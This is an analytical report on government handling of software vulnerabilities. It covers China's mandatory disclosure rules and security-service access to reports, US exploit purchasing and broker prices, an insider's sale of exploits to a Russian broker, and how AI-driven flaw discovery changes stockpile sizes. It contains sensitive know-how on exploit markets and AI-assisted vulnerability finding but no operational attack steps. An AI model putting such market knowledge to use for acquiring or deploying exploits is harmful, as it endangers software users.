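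In November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, told the Apache Software Foundation in the United States about a flaw in Log4j. Developers had built this free component, which records what a program does, into a vast number of products. An attacker could take over many of them by getting the program to record one line of text. Apache released a patch in December. The engineer had followed normal practice, and the Chinese rules allow researchers to inform a maker abroad, but Alibaba Cloud had not promptly told the industry ministry. On 22 December ZDNet reported that the ministry had suspended the company for six months from a partnership that shares information about security threats.

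Apache supplied Log4j, so the rules did not clearly require Alibaba Cloud to report the flaw, unless it counted as a provider because it had built Log4j into its own services. The ministry did not fine the company but withdrew a privilege, which it could probably do without proving a breach. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that researchers "seem" to be required to report flaws in other companies' code too. It is safer to conclude that the ministry expects big companies to report such flaws whatever the text requires, and that those companies now know it.

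### From the industry ministry to the Ministry of State Security

The industry ministry does not publish the reports it receives. Its platform, the NVDB, has five sub-databases, for general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology for government use, connected vehicles and mobile apps. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can log in, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Cary and Del Rosso therefore had to use regulations, membership lists and procurement papers to work out where the reports go.

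The rules require the industry ministry to share reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC runs an older database, the CNVD, and gives partner organisations access so that they can protect their customers. The partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau; Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem; and a university centre in Shanghai that researches both attack and defence.

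Documents support every step so far, but no public document shows that a company's report reaches the Beijing office intact and before the patch, or that the office passes it to hackers. Cary and Del Rosso infer both from the partners' interests, writing that organisations with offensive missions "would be negligent" to ignore such access.

That is a reasonable inference, but some of Cary and Del Rosso's own evidence weakens it. The CNVD published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the industry ministry is not telling manufacturers about flaws, because the CNVD would otherwise have published them once patches came out. But the numbers would also fall if the ministry were not sending its reports to the CNVD, and then the MSS would not be getting them by this route. Cary and Del Rosso themselves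 see signs of a turf fight between the agencies.

The MSS also has a more direct source of vulnerabilities, and the evidence for it is stronger. Its 13th Bureau oversees a separate database, the CNNVD, which 151 security companies had signed up to support by 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for every tier and calculated that the MSS receives at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year from at least 1,190 researchers. These figures are estimates based on the membership requirements, not counts of actual deliveries. Of 103 companies they identified on the industry ministry's lists, 48 also supply the CNNVD.

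The CNNVD's publication dates also offer some evidence of what the MSS did with the flaws it received before 2021. Recorded Future, a security company, studied these dates in 2017, and Devin Thorne describes its findings in The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*. The database took 13 days on average to publish a vulnerability but consistently took much longer to publish the most dangerous ones, and in one case Chinese hackers were using such a flaw during the delay. The CNNVD's monthly reports stop in November 2017, the month Recorded Future published its analysis. The delays don't prove that the MSS gave each flaw to its hackers, but an innocent explanation would have to account for the longer delays in publishing the most dangerous flaws.

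The two routes probably supply different kinds of vulnerability. When a flaw comes through the compulsory route, its maker already knows about it and has a legal duty to repair it, so an attacker gets a head start of days or weeks. Cary and Del Rosso compare vulnerabilities to raspberries because both go bad fast. But a security company that supplies the CNNVD can submit flaws in other companies' products, and if it never tells the makers, those flaws may stay useful for years. The voluntary database may therefore matter more than the compulsory one for a long-term stockpile.

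### The case that the rules are defensive

Just before the rules took effect, Thorne argued that commentators had largely overlooked their defensive purpose. China's software was in poor shape. In 2015 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 found vulnerabilities in 43.9 per cent of more than two million websites, and after it notified the owners, they repaired only 4.7 per cent. Officials also had reason to fear foreign spies. The MSS said in 2019 that a single hacking group had launched almost 4,000 attacks on China, and Qihoo 360 accused a group tied to the CIA of an eleven-year campaign against Chinese agencies and industries. A legal duty to fix known flaws was an obvious response. Thorne still thought China's spies would probably use reported flaws before they were patched.

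Cary and Del Rosso accept that the industry ministry's database probably helps defenders. Security companies with access to the reports could write rules to detect attacks before a patch exists, although Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access. The ministry also has a team that helps mobile app makers fix their apps.

They doubt that defence explains the whole design, because in American figures for 2018 and 2019 the average time between report and patch was only nine days, which leaves a government little time to do anything useful. But nobody outside China knows how long Chinese companies take to patch, and the 2015 survey suggests that many are slow, which weakens the argument.

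Stronger evidence comes from a foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry's database for industrial control systems. The company told Cary and Del Rosso that it received nothing in return about flaws others had found in its products, while reports from Chinese researchers fell sharply. This is one unnamed company's account, but a system built only to get flaws fixed would have told the company about them.

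### Microsoft's claim about zero-day use

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* provided the first evidence that the rules had changed what Chinese hackers do. It described a rise in the number of zero-days used by groups based in China and called this a "likely" result of the rules. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded from this that fears of stockpiling had probably come true.

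Microsoft is well placed to count attacks because so many of them hit its products, but its explanation for the rise is much less certain. As Cary and Del Rosso note, it had less than a year of data. Chinese groups might have used more zero-days even without the rules, or investigators might have become better at detecting them. Showing that the rules were responsible would require matching specific flaws that companies reported to the ministry with attacks that began after the report and before the patch. A foreign company that files reports could check its own, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

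Later figures make the claim harder to support. Recorded Future counted twelve zero-days used by Chinese groups in 2023 and five in 2024. By the time of its 2025 analysis, it had attributed to China ten of the 104 found worldwide that year. The rules were in force throughout. Recorded Future suggests that China is saving its best flaws for a crisis and meanwhile using older ones that its targets have not patched, though it acknowledges that outsiders have incomplete information. China may well be doing this. But if a rise in attacks is taken as evidence that the rules supply hackers with flaws, and a fall as evidence that the state is hoarding them, the number of attacks cannot test either idea.

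### How this differs from the American process

Under the VEP, an American agency that wants to keep a flaw secret must justify doing so to departments that do no spying. Cary and Del Rosso point out that the United States cannot compel companies or private researchers to report the flaws they find. China compels its companies to report but has published no procedure for deciding what its security services may do with the reports. Officials may weigh defence against offence in private, but no outside body checks the result. No Chinese agency has published even a partial count like the American one for 2023.

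The Chinese rules also affect the American decision. If the VEP board votes to disclose the flaw in the hypothetical mail server, the NSA tells the company, and if the company sells the server in China, it has two days to tell the industry ministry. If the patch takes a month, Chinese officials would know about an unpatched flaw in every customer's email for about four weeks. They could also search their own networks for signs that the NSA had used it. An agency that wanted to keep the flaw secret could give the board this as a reason not to disclose it. But the added risk lasts only until customers install the patch, while secrecy leaves them exposed for as long as it continues.

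### When a Chinese company's AI model finds the flaw

The rules do not distinguish between a flaw that a person finds and one that an AI model finds, so a company's duty depends on whose product has the flaw. If a Chinese company's model finds a flaw in the company's own software, the two-day deadline applies. If the flaw is in another company's product, the rules treat the company that found it as a researcher. It may tell the maker but no one else abroad. It does not have to tell the ministry, though after the Log4j case a large company would be unwise not to.

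Qihoo 360, now usually called 360, is the clearest example. In June 2026 it launched Tulongfeng, an AI system in which many agents work together to find vulnerabilities, write exploits for them and test whether they are real. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reported that the system had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which regulators had confirmed 105 as high-risk. By late October the total had passed 15,000, according to 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026). The company supplied these figures itself. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, says Tulongfeng matches Claude Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities, but concedes that China's underlying models are 20 to 30 per cent behind. In April the researcher Eugenio Benincasa had told SecurityWeek that 360's earlier claims suggested it might have a similar ability.

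Some of these flaws reached the makers. Microsoft acknowledged several, including one that had been in Windows for five years and another that had been in Office for eight. 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), a text supplied by 360, reports 13 zero-days in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. The project had confirmed 12 and fixed five. The 105 confirmations show that the state received some of the findings too, but 360 has not said which regulator confirmed them, or whether it learned of them before the makers did. In 2017 the company's chief executive called vulnerabilities "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

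If 360's totals are right, its system found roughly 90 vulnerabilities a day between June and October. At that rate, it could meet the CNNVD's yearly quota for a top-tier company in less than half a day, and the combined minimum for all 151 companies in about three weeks. Many of the findings may be minor, and a large share may come from customers testing their own code. But suppliers among these customers must tell the state within two days about any flaw the system finds in their products. More than 500 companies have connected to Tulongfeng, including the makers of China's main home-grown operating systems.

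The rules have not changed to deal with this. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as in force, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, treat them as current law. No public guidance appears to explain how a company should meet the two-day deadline when its model finds hundreds of flaws.

The state has been working on the institutions around the rules. In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published the first results of a test for AI agents that find vulnerabilities, and Tulongfeng was the first product to pass. CAICT is also one of four bodies that oversee the industry ministry's database. In 2019 it hired a company to automate the checking and scoring of reports, which the ministry will need to handle this many of them. On 10 November the database and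 18 platforms that collect flaws from researchers signed a self-discipline pact. 钛媒体's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reports that the pact covers registration, user management, and the handling of flaws from collection to publication.

Flaws found by American models can enter the same system. If Anthropic's model finds a flaw in a commercial product and Anthropic tells the maker, a maker that sells in China must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Most volunteers who maintain open-source software do no business in China and don't have to report. But a Chinese company that has built their code into its own product must report the flaw once it learns of it. The MSS can therefore benefit from flaws that AI finds without running a leading model itself, as long as the reports reach it and patches come slowly.

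## How governments buy exploits

Unlike the Chinese government, the American government cannot order companies to report the vulnerabilities they find, so its agencies buy vulnerabilities as well as search for them. Buyers and sellers keep quiet about the trade, and most of what outsiders know comes from court cases, leaked emails and interviews. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous online compilation, collects about 150 prices from such sources. It gets the date of at least one court sentence wrong, so its figures should be treated with some caution. According to one figure, from a leaked American budget, the NSA set aside $25.1 million in 2013 for secret purchases of vulnerabilities.

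### From researcher to agency

Suppose that a freelance researcher in São Paulo, rather than an NSA analyst, finds the flaw in the mail server. Buyers will pay her more for a working exploit than for the flaw alone, and more still for an exploit chain, a set of exploits run in sequence to take control of the whole machine. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study for the Atlantic Council, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) found that attacking modern business systems often requires a chain. Her interviewees said that developing an exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time work. In the early 2000s, it took days or weeks.

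The researcher then has to find a buyer, which is hard without friends in government. Many of the contracts are secret and require security clearances, which foreigners generally cannot get. She therefore sells to a broker, who may sell to another broker or to a small company that works for a large defence contractor such as L3Harris. The large contractor holds the contract with the agency. A former official in the White House cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might take $100,000 for a flaw that costs the final customer $750,000 to $1 million.

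Brokers admit to much smaller margins. The compilation records commissions of 15 to 17 per cent, and it would take about a dozen of those in a row to produce the official's figures. Most of the increase must come from middlemen who buy flaws and resell them at a profit, or from the work companies do to turn a flaw into a tested exploit chain, but the official's example doesn't separate the two.

An agency can buy a single exploit or pay a yearly fee for everything a company finds. Less skilled customers buy a complete spyware service, which the seller keeps working as targets update their phones. The best-known is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on the first ten iPhones or Android phones, according to a price list leaked in 2016.

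Contracts also specify who else may have the exploit and when the seller gets paid. Hacking Team, a spyware company whose emails leaked in 2015, paid a Russian researcher between $39,000 and $45,000 each for three exploits that he could still sell to others. It paid $95,000 for an exclusive Windows exploit. For one of the Russian's exploits, it paid half the price first and the rest in two monthly instalments. Paying in stages protects the buyer, who can stop if a patch makes the exploit useless.

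Agencies also add secrecy terms. Sellers told DeSombre Bernsen that some government customers won't say what they want to break into, so a company can spend months on an exploit nobody intends to buy. Others have bought a company's entire catalogue to hide which item they wanted. Some refuse to let a supplier sell the same exploit to another American agency. A secrecy agreement can also keep a purchased flaw out of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

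None of this guarantees that the buyer is the only holder. If a second party has the same exploit, the seller can claim that party found the flaw independently, and the buyer has no way to check. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure an exploit is theirs alone. This makes the "nobody but us" test less reliable for purchased flaws, because the official applying it relies partly on the seller's word.

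### What exploits cost

| Date | What the buyer got or wanted | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A Linux flaw, sold to an American agency | $50,000 | Sale, from the seller's account |
| 2014 | An exclusive Windows exploit, sold to Hacking Team | $95,000, down from $150,000 | Sale, from leaked emails |
| 2016 | A way into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, sold to the FBI | $900,000 | Sale, from press reports |
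| 2024 | An exploit chain for Android phones | $5 million | Broker's public offer |
| 2024 | An exploit chain for iPhones | $7 million | Broker's public offer |
| 2024 | A break-in by text message that needs no click from the victim | $9 million | Broker's public offer |

*What Is a Bug Worth?*, an article on the same website as the compilation, reports that the three offers come from a broker named Crowdfense. In 2015 another broker, Zerodium, advertised $500,000 for an iPhone chain. The fourteenfold rise in price over nine years fits the interviewees' account that phones have become much harder to break into.

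Advertised prices are maximums, however, and the compilation estimates that brokers usually pay 30 to 70 per cent of them. Even actual sale prices are a poor guide to what the next exploit will cost. For the Linux flaw in the table, one agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of the system, and another offered $10,000. The seller, Charlie Miller, accepted $50,000 without that condition.

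No confirmed price for an exploit sold in 2026 appears to be public. The Atlantic Council examined brokers and resellers again in March 2026, and its *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes them as essential to the supply chain and their secrecy as a gap in current policy. Criminals are also still buying exploits. In December, Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, reported on a study of the shadow market in zero-days by the security company BI.ZONE.

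### The American and Chinese supply chains

DeSombre Bernsen worked on her comparison of the United States and China from June 2024 to March 2025. She reviewed the literature, collected data on hacking contests, and interviewed about thirty people, most of them anonymously. The interviewees included founders of exploit companies in the United States and its closest intelligence allies, current and former officials, and researchers who study China. She acknowledges that many of them are colleagues and that one is her husband, who runs an American military research programme on exploit chains. Her account of China is less direct than her account of the American market because it relies heavily on outside analysts and leaked documents.

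In her description, American agencies pay a great deal for stealthy exploits that almost never fail, because a failure can alert the target. They may also require a third party to test each exploit, and the software's maker may find and patch the flaw in the meantime. The paperwork favours large contractors, although small firms and foreign researchers do much of the work. American technology companies also work against their own government, since Google, Apple and Microsoft spend heavily on fixing the flaws that its agencies pay to exploit.

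Chinese agencies accept a higher risk of detection in return for speed, and even city police forces buy hacking services directly. The contractor i-Soon, whose internal files leaked, listed more than 56 government clients on its website. American exploit companies mostly supply tools, but i-Soon also did the hacking itself and sold what it stole. According to an American indictment of March 2025, cited in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Chinese clients paid $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account. At those rates, a Chinese agency could have bought the contents of a foreign ministry's most important mailboxes for less than an American agency might pay just for the exploit needed to break into them.

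The Chinese state also gets more use out of each flaw. Analysts told DeSombre Bernsen that an elite team uses a zero-day first and other groups receive it once someone else has discovered it. In early 2021 one Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft. Several other Chinese groups were using it before the patch came out in March, and mass attacks began the day after its release. An American agency would more often have stopped using the exploit once others knew of it.

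Hacking contests supply governments with both software flaws and recruits. In 2018 China in effect barred its researchers from contests abroad and required organisers at home to tell the police ministry about any vulnerabilities found. Chinese entries at Pwn2Own, the leading Western contest for breaking into real products, fell to zero. China's replacement, the Tianfu Cup, began the same year. Its entries go straight to the police ministry, which has used them against Uyghurs and other minorities. If an entry is not yet a complete exploit chain, the ministry passes it to private companies to finish.

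China's ten largest hacking contests average more than 11,000 participants each, compared with about 2,000 for the US Cyber Open, the main contest the American government supports. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because American students mostly compete in events run by universities and companies. The United States had more registered teams than any other country on CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, though the site is used mainly in the West.

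DeSombre Bernsen recommends larger budgets and a government-sponsored broker that would buy directly from researchers. Many of her interviewees sell exploits and would profit from larger budgets, but the broker would cut out some of the middlemen she spoke to.

### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Peter Williams, an Australian, spent several years at his country's signals intelligence agency before moving to the private sector. According to Uren (2025), he joined a company that later became part of Trenchant, the hacking division of L3Harris. Azimuth Security, which had unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone for the FBI, also became part of Trenchant. Williams rose to become Trenchant's general manager.

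The former general manager of a U.S. defense contractor stole eight exploit components over three years that his employer sold only to the American government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes an ordinary commercial arrangement, with written contracts, a first payment for each sale and further payments for technical support. The department does not name the broker, but Uren identifies it as Operation Zero, which has advertised prices of up to $20 million. ForkLog reports that Operation Zero's main rule was to sell to clients outside NATO, especially state intelligence agencies.

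Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and received 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. The United States imposed sanctions on the broker the same day. A prosecutor said Williams had sold the tools for up to $4 million, while the court ordered him to give up $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per component. His employer lost $35 million. His prices are weak evidence of what the tools were worth to the agencies that used them, because a thief cannot bargain as a legitimate seller can.

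Some of Trenchant's work may also have reached suspected Russian spies and Chinese criminals. In 2025 Google found a 23-component iPhone-hacking kit named Coruna. Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports that a spyware company's customer was using it in February and suspected Russian spies were using it against Ukrainians by July. Chinese criminals later used it to steal money. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch, in a report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit. VPN Central's *Coruna iPhone exploit kit tied to Russian spies* notes that Google did not name L3Harris and said it was unclear how the kit had spread. A connection to Williams's thefts is therefore plausible but unproven.

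The thieves who took EternalBlue stole it from the NSA, but Williams ran the supplier he stole from, so he didn't need to hack it. An agency that buys exploits has to trust every company in the supply chain to guard its copies, and a longer chain gives more insiders the chance to steal them.

### Who used zero-days in 2025

Google's threat researchers count the zero-days that attackers used before a patch was public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. For the first time, the researchers attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware companies and their customers than to state espionage groups.

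Google could link only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to a type of attacker. Decipher's *Google* (2026) reports that spyware companies accounted for 18 of those 42 (43 per cent), state groups for 15 (36 per cent) and criminals after money for nine. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* explains that the 18 include some "likely" cases. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* gives the firm attributions alone as 15 for spyware companies and 12 for states, so the spyware companies still lead by three.

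Spyware companies sell to governments, so these figures suggest that states are doing more of their hacking with tools they have bought, not that they are hacking less. Google counts individual flaws, and some phone exploits it found in 2025 chained three or more, which raises the total for companies that specialise in phones. The count of 90 also excludes exploits that sit unused in stockpiles or are used without anyone noticing.

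Charrier and colleagues also describe a way to obtain flaws without paying for them. In one campaign, hackers linked to China broke into technology companies and took internal documents that may have included source code. Any source code would have let them search for new flaws in those companies' products.

### How AI could change the trade

In May 2026 Google reported the first known case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, according to Rowe's *Google Reports a First* (2026). By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing how quickly vulnerabilities were discovered and exploited.

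The cost of finding a flaw has dropped quickly. The security company Xint asked seven generally available AI models to find one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Early in 2026, the best model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 and failed. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that a model found the flaw for $43 in July, and that by September it took thirteen minutes and about $4. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and its testers knew the flaw existed. A real search would also mean paying to check code where nothing turns up, and V8 is open-source, which makes it easier to read than most commercial software.

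Even so, the researcher in the official's example got $100,000 for one flaw, more than five times what Anthropic spent on its whole search of OpenBSD. An agency with its own model and analysts has much less reason to buy individual flaws. It also avoids middlemen, doubts about exclusivity and the risk that a supplier's employee will steal exploits, as Williams did, though its own staff could still steal them. DeSombre Bernsen finished her interviews a year before Mythos Preview, so her finding that exploits were becoming harder and more expensive to make may be out of date.

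Companies that sell finished tools are in a stronger position, because somebody still has to join the exploits together, test them until they almost never fail, and repair them after each update. DeSombre Bernsen notes that real operations often depend on exploits for obscure equipment used in one region or industry. A supplier that owns such equipment and knows who uses it still has something to sell. People in the business disagree about where this leads. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, written for the security firm Margin Research, d'Antoine (2026) calls the market's future "one of the most hotly debated topics today".

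Small buyers could gain the most from AI models that find flaws. A minor intelligence service that could never employ a team of exploit developers has had to buy spyware such as Pegasus, at more than a million dollars for the first ten phones. With a capable model whose safeguards allowed the work, it could find some flaws itself, though it would still need people to run the operation. Easier discovery also hurts everyone who holds secret flaws, because, as an executive argues in IT Brief New Zealand, a flaw loses value when others are more likely to find it.

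### Who would gain or lose from a halt

A halt to AI development would keep AI from taking over the exploit work that models cannot yet do reliably. This would benefit independent exploit developers, the brokers who sell for them, and spyware companies, whose customers pay because they can't build the tools themselves. The market would still not return to what it was in 2024, because existing models would continue to find flaws for a few dollars.

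Agencies that expect to use their own models instead of buying exploits would lose the most from a halt to AI, along with the AI companies that hope to sell to them. Small buyers would lose the cheaper and better tools they were waiting for. Large defence contractors would lose less, because they hold the clearances and contracts and can charge for an exploit whether a person or a model found it.

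A halt to AI development would both help and hurt China. Its contests and contractors give it a large trained workforce, which would be more valuable if AI hacking tools stopped improving. But China's underlying models trail America's, as the founder of 360 concedes, and a simultaneous halt in both countries would preserve that gap. Chinese security services would do better under a rule that let Chinese companies catch up first, which American agencies would be least likely to accept.

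## What AI discovery does to the size and value of a stockpile

An agency that keeps vulnerabilities secret is always losing some of them. Other people find the same flaws, software makers rewrite the code, and thieves publish the exploits. An AI model can help the agency find new vulnerabilities, but similar models help everyone else find the ones the agency already holds. The stockpile will grow or shrink depending on which effect is larger.

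### How long flaws stayed secret before AI

Much of what outsiders know about these losses comes from one unusual dataset. Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016, and the exploits for them, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) describes these zero-days as the type of flaw that governments might be tempted to keep. They lasted an average of 6.9 years before the public learned of them, and the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws over a single year.

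A quarter of the flaws RAND studied became public within a year and a half, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*. RAND found no characteristic that predicted how long a flaw would stay secret, so an agency could not tell which of its flaws would last.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, found that rediscovery was more common. They counted how often a second person independently found the same flaw in Chrome, Android and other software. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. Earlier studies had reported between 1 and 9 per cent. In the first version of the paper, they combined their rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA was using, and suggested that rediscovery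 of the American government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. That figure is no more reliable than the estimate of the NSA's holdings.

The RAND and Harvard rates differ partly because they count different things. RAND could count a rediscovery only if somebody made the flaw public. It would miss a flaw that a Russian team found and kept secret, so its rate probably understates how often rivals share a secret. The Harvard rate comes from popular software that many researchers search at the same time, often for rewards. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure, which suggests that people were often examining the same code with the same tools. Those researchers have already missed a flaw that has been stockpiled for five years, so the Harvard rate probably overstates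 how quickly a stockpile loses its value.

Rediscoveries that nobody publishes also matter to an agency. Ablon pointed out that when an agency discloses a flaw its adversary does not know about, it gives the adversary an advantage, because the adversary can repair its systems while keeping its own secret flaws in reserve. This argument for secrecy is much weaker if the adversary already knows about the flaw.

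Both studies predate AI models that can find vulnerabilities. Two agencies that run the same commercial model over the same program are more likely to find the same flaws than two human analysts, who bring different experience and often notice different mistakes. Flaws found with widely available models will therefore probably stay secret for less time than those in RAND's data.

### A formula for the size of a stockpile

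Suppose an agency adds *a* flaws to its stockpile each year and loses a fraction *r* of those it holds. A stockpile of *S* flaws then changes by *a* − *rS* a year. Losses rise with the size of the stockpile, so a small one grows and a large one shrinks until losses equal additions, at *S* = *a*/*r*.

An average life of 6.9 years means *r* is 1/6.9, or about 14.5 per cent. If the agency adds 50 flaws a year, its stock settles at 50 × 6.9, or 345. The 50 is illustrative, since no agency publishes the number it keeps.

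The formula assumes that every flaw has the same risk of being lost each year, which fits RAND's data fairly well. With an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the flaws should be gone after 2 years and a quarter should survive past 9.6. RAND found 1.5 and 9.5 years.

The 5.7 per cent rate would give a much larger stock of nearly 880 flaws. But *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a set of conference slides by Ablon, defines such a rate as the share of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. A stockpile also loses flaws when the holder reveals them or somebody leaks them, so the average life of a flaw is a better guide to total losses.

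The table shows how the result changes if AI multiplies the agency's finds by ten, or its losses, or both.

| Case | Flaws added each year | Average life of a flaw | Size at which the stock settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 6.9 years | 345 |
| Everyone except the agency uses AI | 50 | About 8 months | About 35 |
| The agency and everyone else use AI | 500 | About 8 months | 345 |
| Only the agency uses AI | 500 | 6.9 years | About 3,450 |
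| Training halts, but existing models stay in use | The rate at the time of the halt | The average at the time of the halt | Current finds divided by the current loss rate |

The stock grows only if the agency's finds rise by a larger factor than its losses. This does not depend on the illustrative 50 or RAND's 6.9 years, because both cancel out in the ratio of the new stock to the old one.

A halt would therefore not return the stockpile to its 2016 size. If AI had tripled the agency's discovery rate and multiplied its loss rate by five before training stopped, the stockpile would settle at 345 × 3/5, or 207 zero-days. But both rates could keep changing after a halt as more companies and agencies learned to use the existing models.

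The stock also takes time to reach its new size, and it falls faster than it rises. If everyone except the agency started using AI, half of the drop from 345 flaws to 35 would happen within six months, and about 107 flaws would remain after a year. If only the agency used AI, its stock would grow to about 760 flaws after one year and take nearly five years to get halfway from 345 to 3,450.

A short lead in AI would therefore add only modestly to the stockpile. If an agency alone had the new tools for six months, it could build its stockpile from 345 to about 560. Once others caught up, the stockpile would start falling back to 345. Recent leads have been short. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

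### What the formula leaves out

Two stockpiles of 345 flaws can differ greatly in value. When everyone uses AI, the agency keeps the same number of flaws but has to replace most of them every year, and many become public before it can use them. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said that an exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months to build. About 93 per cent of flaws would survive a six-month wait at the pre-AI loss rate, but fewer than half would if the rate were ten times higher. If the agency could build exploits in the 22 days RAND reported, about 92 per cent would survive even at the higher rate. An agency that uses AI only for discovery could therefore have many flaws but few working exploits.

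Shorter exploit lifetimes also make it harder to keep watching a target. According to the Atlantic Council, the spyware company NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-day exploits and switched between them as technology companies issued patches. An agency with a single exploit that lasts 6.9 years has time to look for a replacement, but if exploits last eight months, it needs spares ready for every product it cares about.

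The formula also counts every flaw equally, though a complete iPhone exploit chain can sell for millions and a printer flaw may be almost worthless. An agency could therefore add to its stockpile and still lose the few exploits that provide most of its intelligence.

A more serious omission is that the supply of flaws is limited. Suppose the agency and everyone else all search ten times harder. At first the agency finds 500 flaws a year, because decades of old mistakes remain in the code. Once searchers have found those, they can't find flaws faster than programmers write new ones. The agency's share of the searching hasn't changed, so it goes back to finding 50 a year. Its loss rate stays ten times higher, so the stock falls to about 35. On these assumptions, the 345 in the table's third case is only temporary.

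The amount of new code then matters more than how hard anyone searches. Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security) that patching a flaw denies it to attackers forever, but that programs written by AI are generally full of new vulnerabilities. He leaves open whether AI will get better at writing secure code. If AI doubled the number of new usable flaws, the stock of 35 would also double.

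Better tools can also make more flaws findable. In a Cambridge dissertation written long before AI discovery, Ozment presented evidence that people were finding vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system more and more slowly. At least part of that slowdown must have reflected the limits of their tools rather than a shortage of flaws, because Mythos Preview later found one that people had missed for 27 years.

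A halt to AI training could leave an agency with fewer zero-days, but it could expect to keep them secret for longer. Software makers could gradually repair the flaws that existing models can find, leaving those that only skilled people can discover. If training continues, each stronger model may expose flaws that earlier models missed, and whoever gets the model first can collect them before the software makers do.

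### Discovery and patching in 2026

Agencies don't publish the flaws they find, so public evidence mostly concerns the ones they lose. By mid-November, more than twice as many vulnerabilities had been made public in 2026 as in all of 2025. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was about 3.6 times the 2025 level. If the chance of an outsider finding a given secret flaw had risen by the same factors, the average life of a secret would have dropped from 6.9 years to between two and three and a half. An agency with 345 flaws that still added 50 a year would eventually see its stock fall to between 95 and 170. To stay at 345, it would have to multiply the number it finds each year by the same factors.

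Those estimates are rough, and they probably overstate the losses that matter. Many of the additional flaws found are in software that no agency wants to attack. In 2025 Google counted 90 zero-days used in attacks, or about one for every 500 vulnerabilities made public that year. Attackers use so few flaws that a large increase in the number found may barely affect an agency's best exploits.

On the other hand, a software maker can disable a secret flaw without finding it. The September study by Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI was changing which types of vulnerabilities people discover and how fast they discover them. Jack Cable, who worked on the US government's guidance on designing secure software, told a 2026 conference run by AI Engineer that nearly all the flaws found by leading models belong to familiar classes. A maker can sometimes block an entire class with one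 control, such as a rule that stops a program from writing outside its assigned memory. Such a control would also disable flaws of that class in an agency's stockpile, even if no outsider had noticed them.

Software makers with enough money and staff are already fixing bugs in bulk. Gibson and Laporte said on the podcast *Security Now* in August 2026 that two successive versions of Chrome had fixed a total of 1,072 bugs. Not every bug is a vulnerability, but an agency holding a few secret flaws in Chrome would have had good reason to check whether they still worked.

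Open-source projects run by volunteers patch flaws much more slowly. At the start of September, Anthropic had reported about 1,900 flaws to them that, as far as it knew, were still unpatched. Two months later, that backlog had grown to nearly 4,500. Maintainers patched only about 200 in that time. At that pace, they would need about three and a half years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. Anthropic may not know of every patch, but the backlog could be shrinking only if it had missed most of them.

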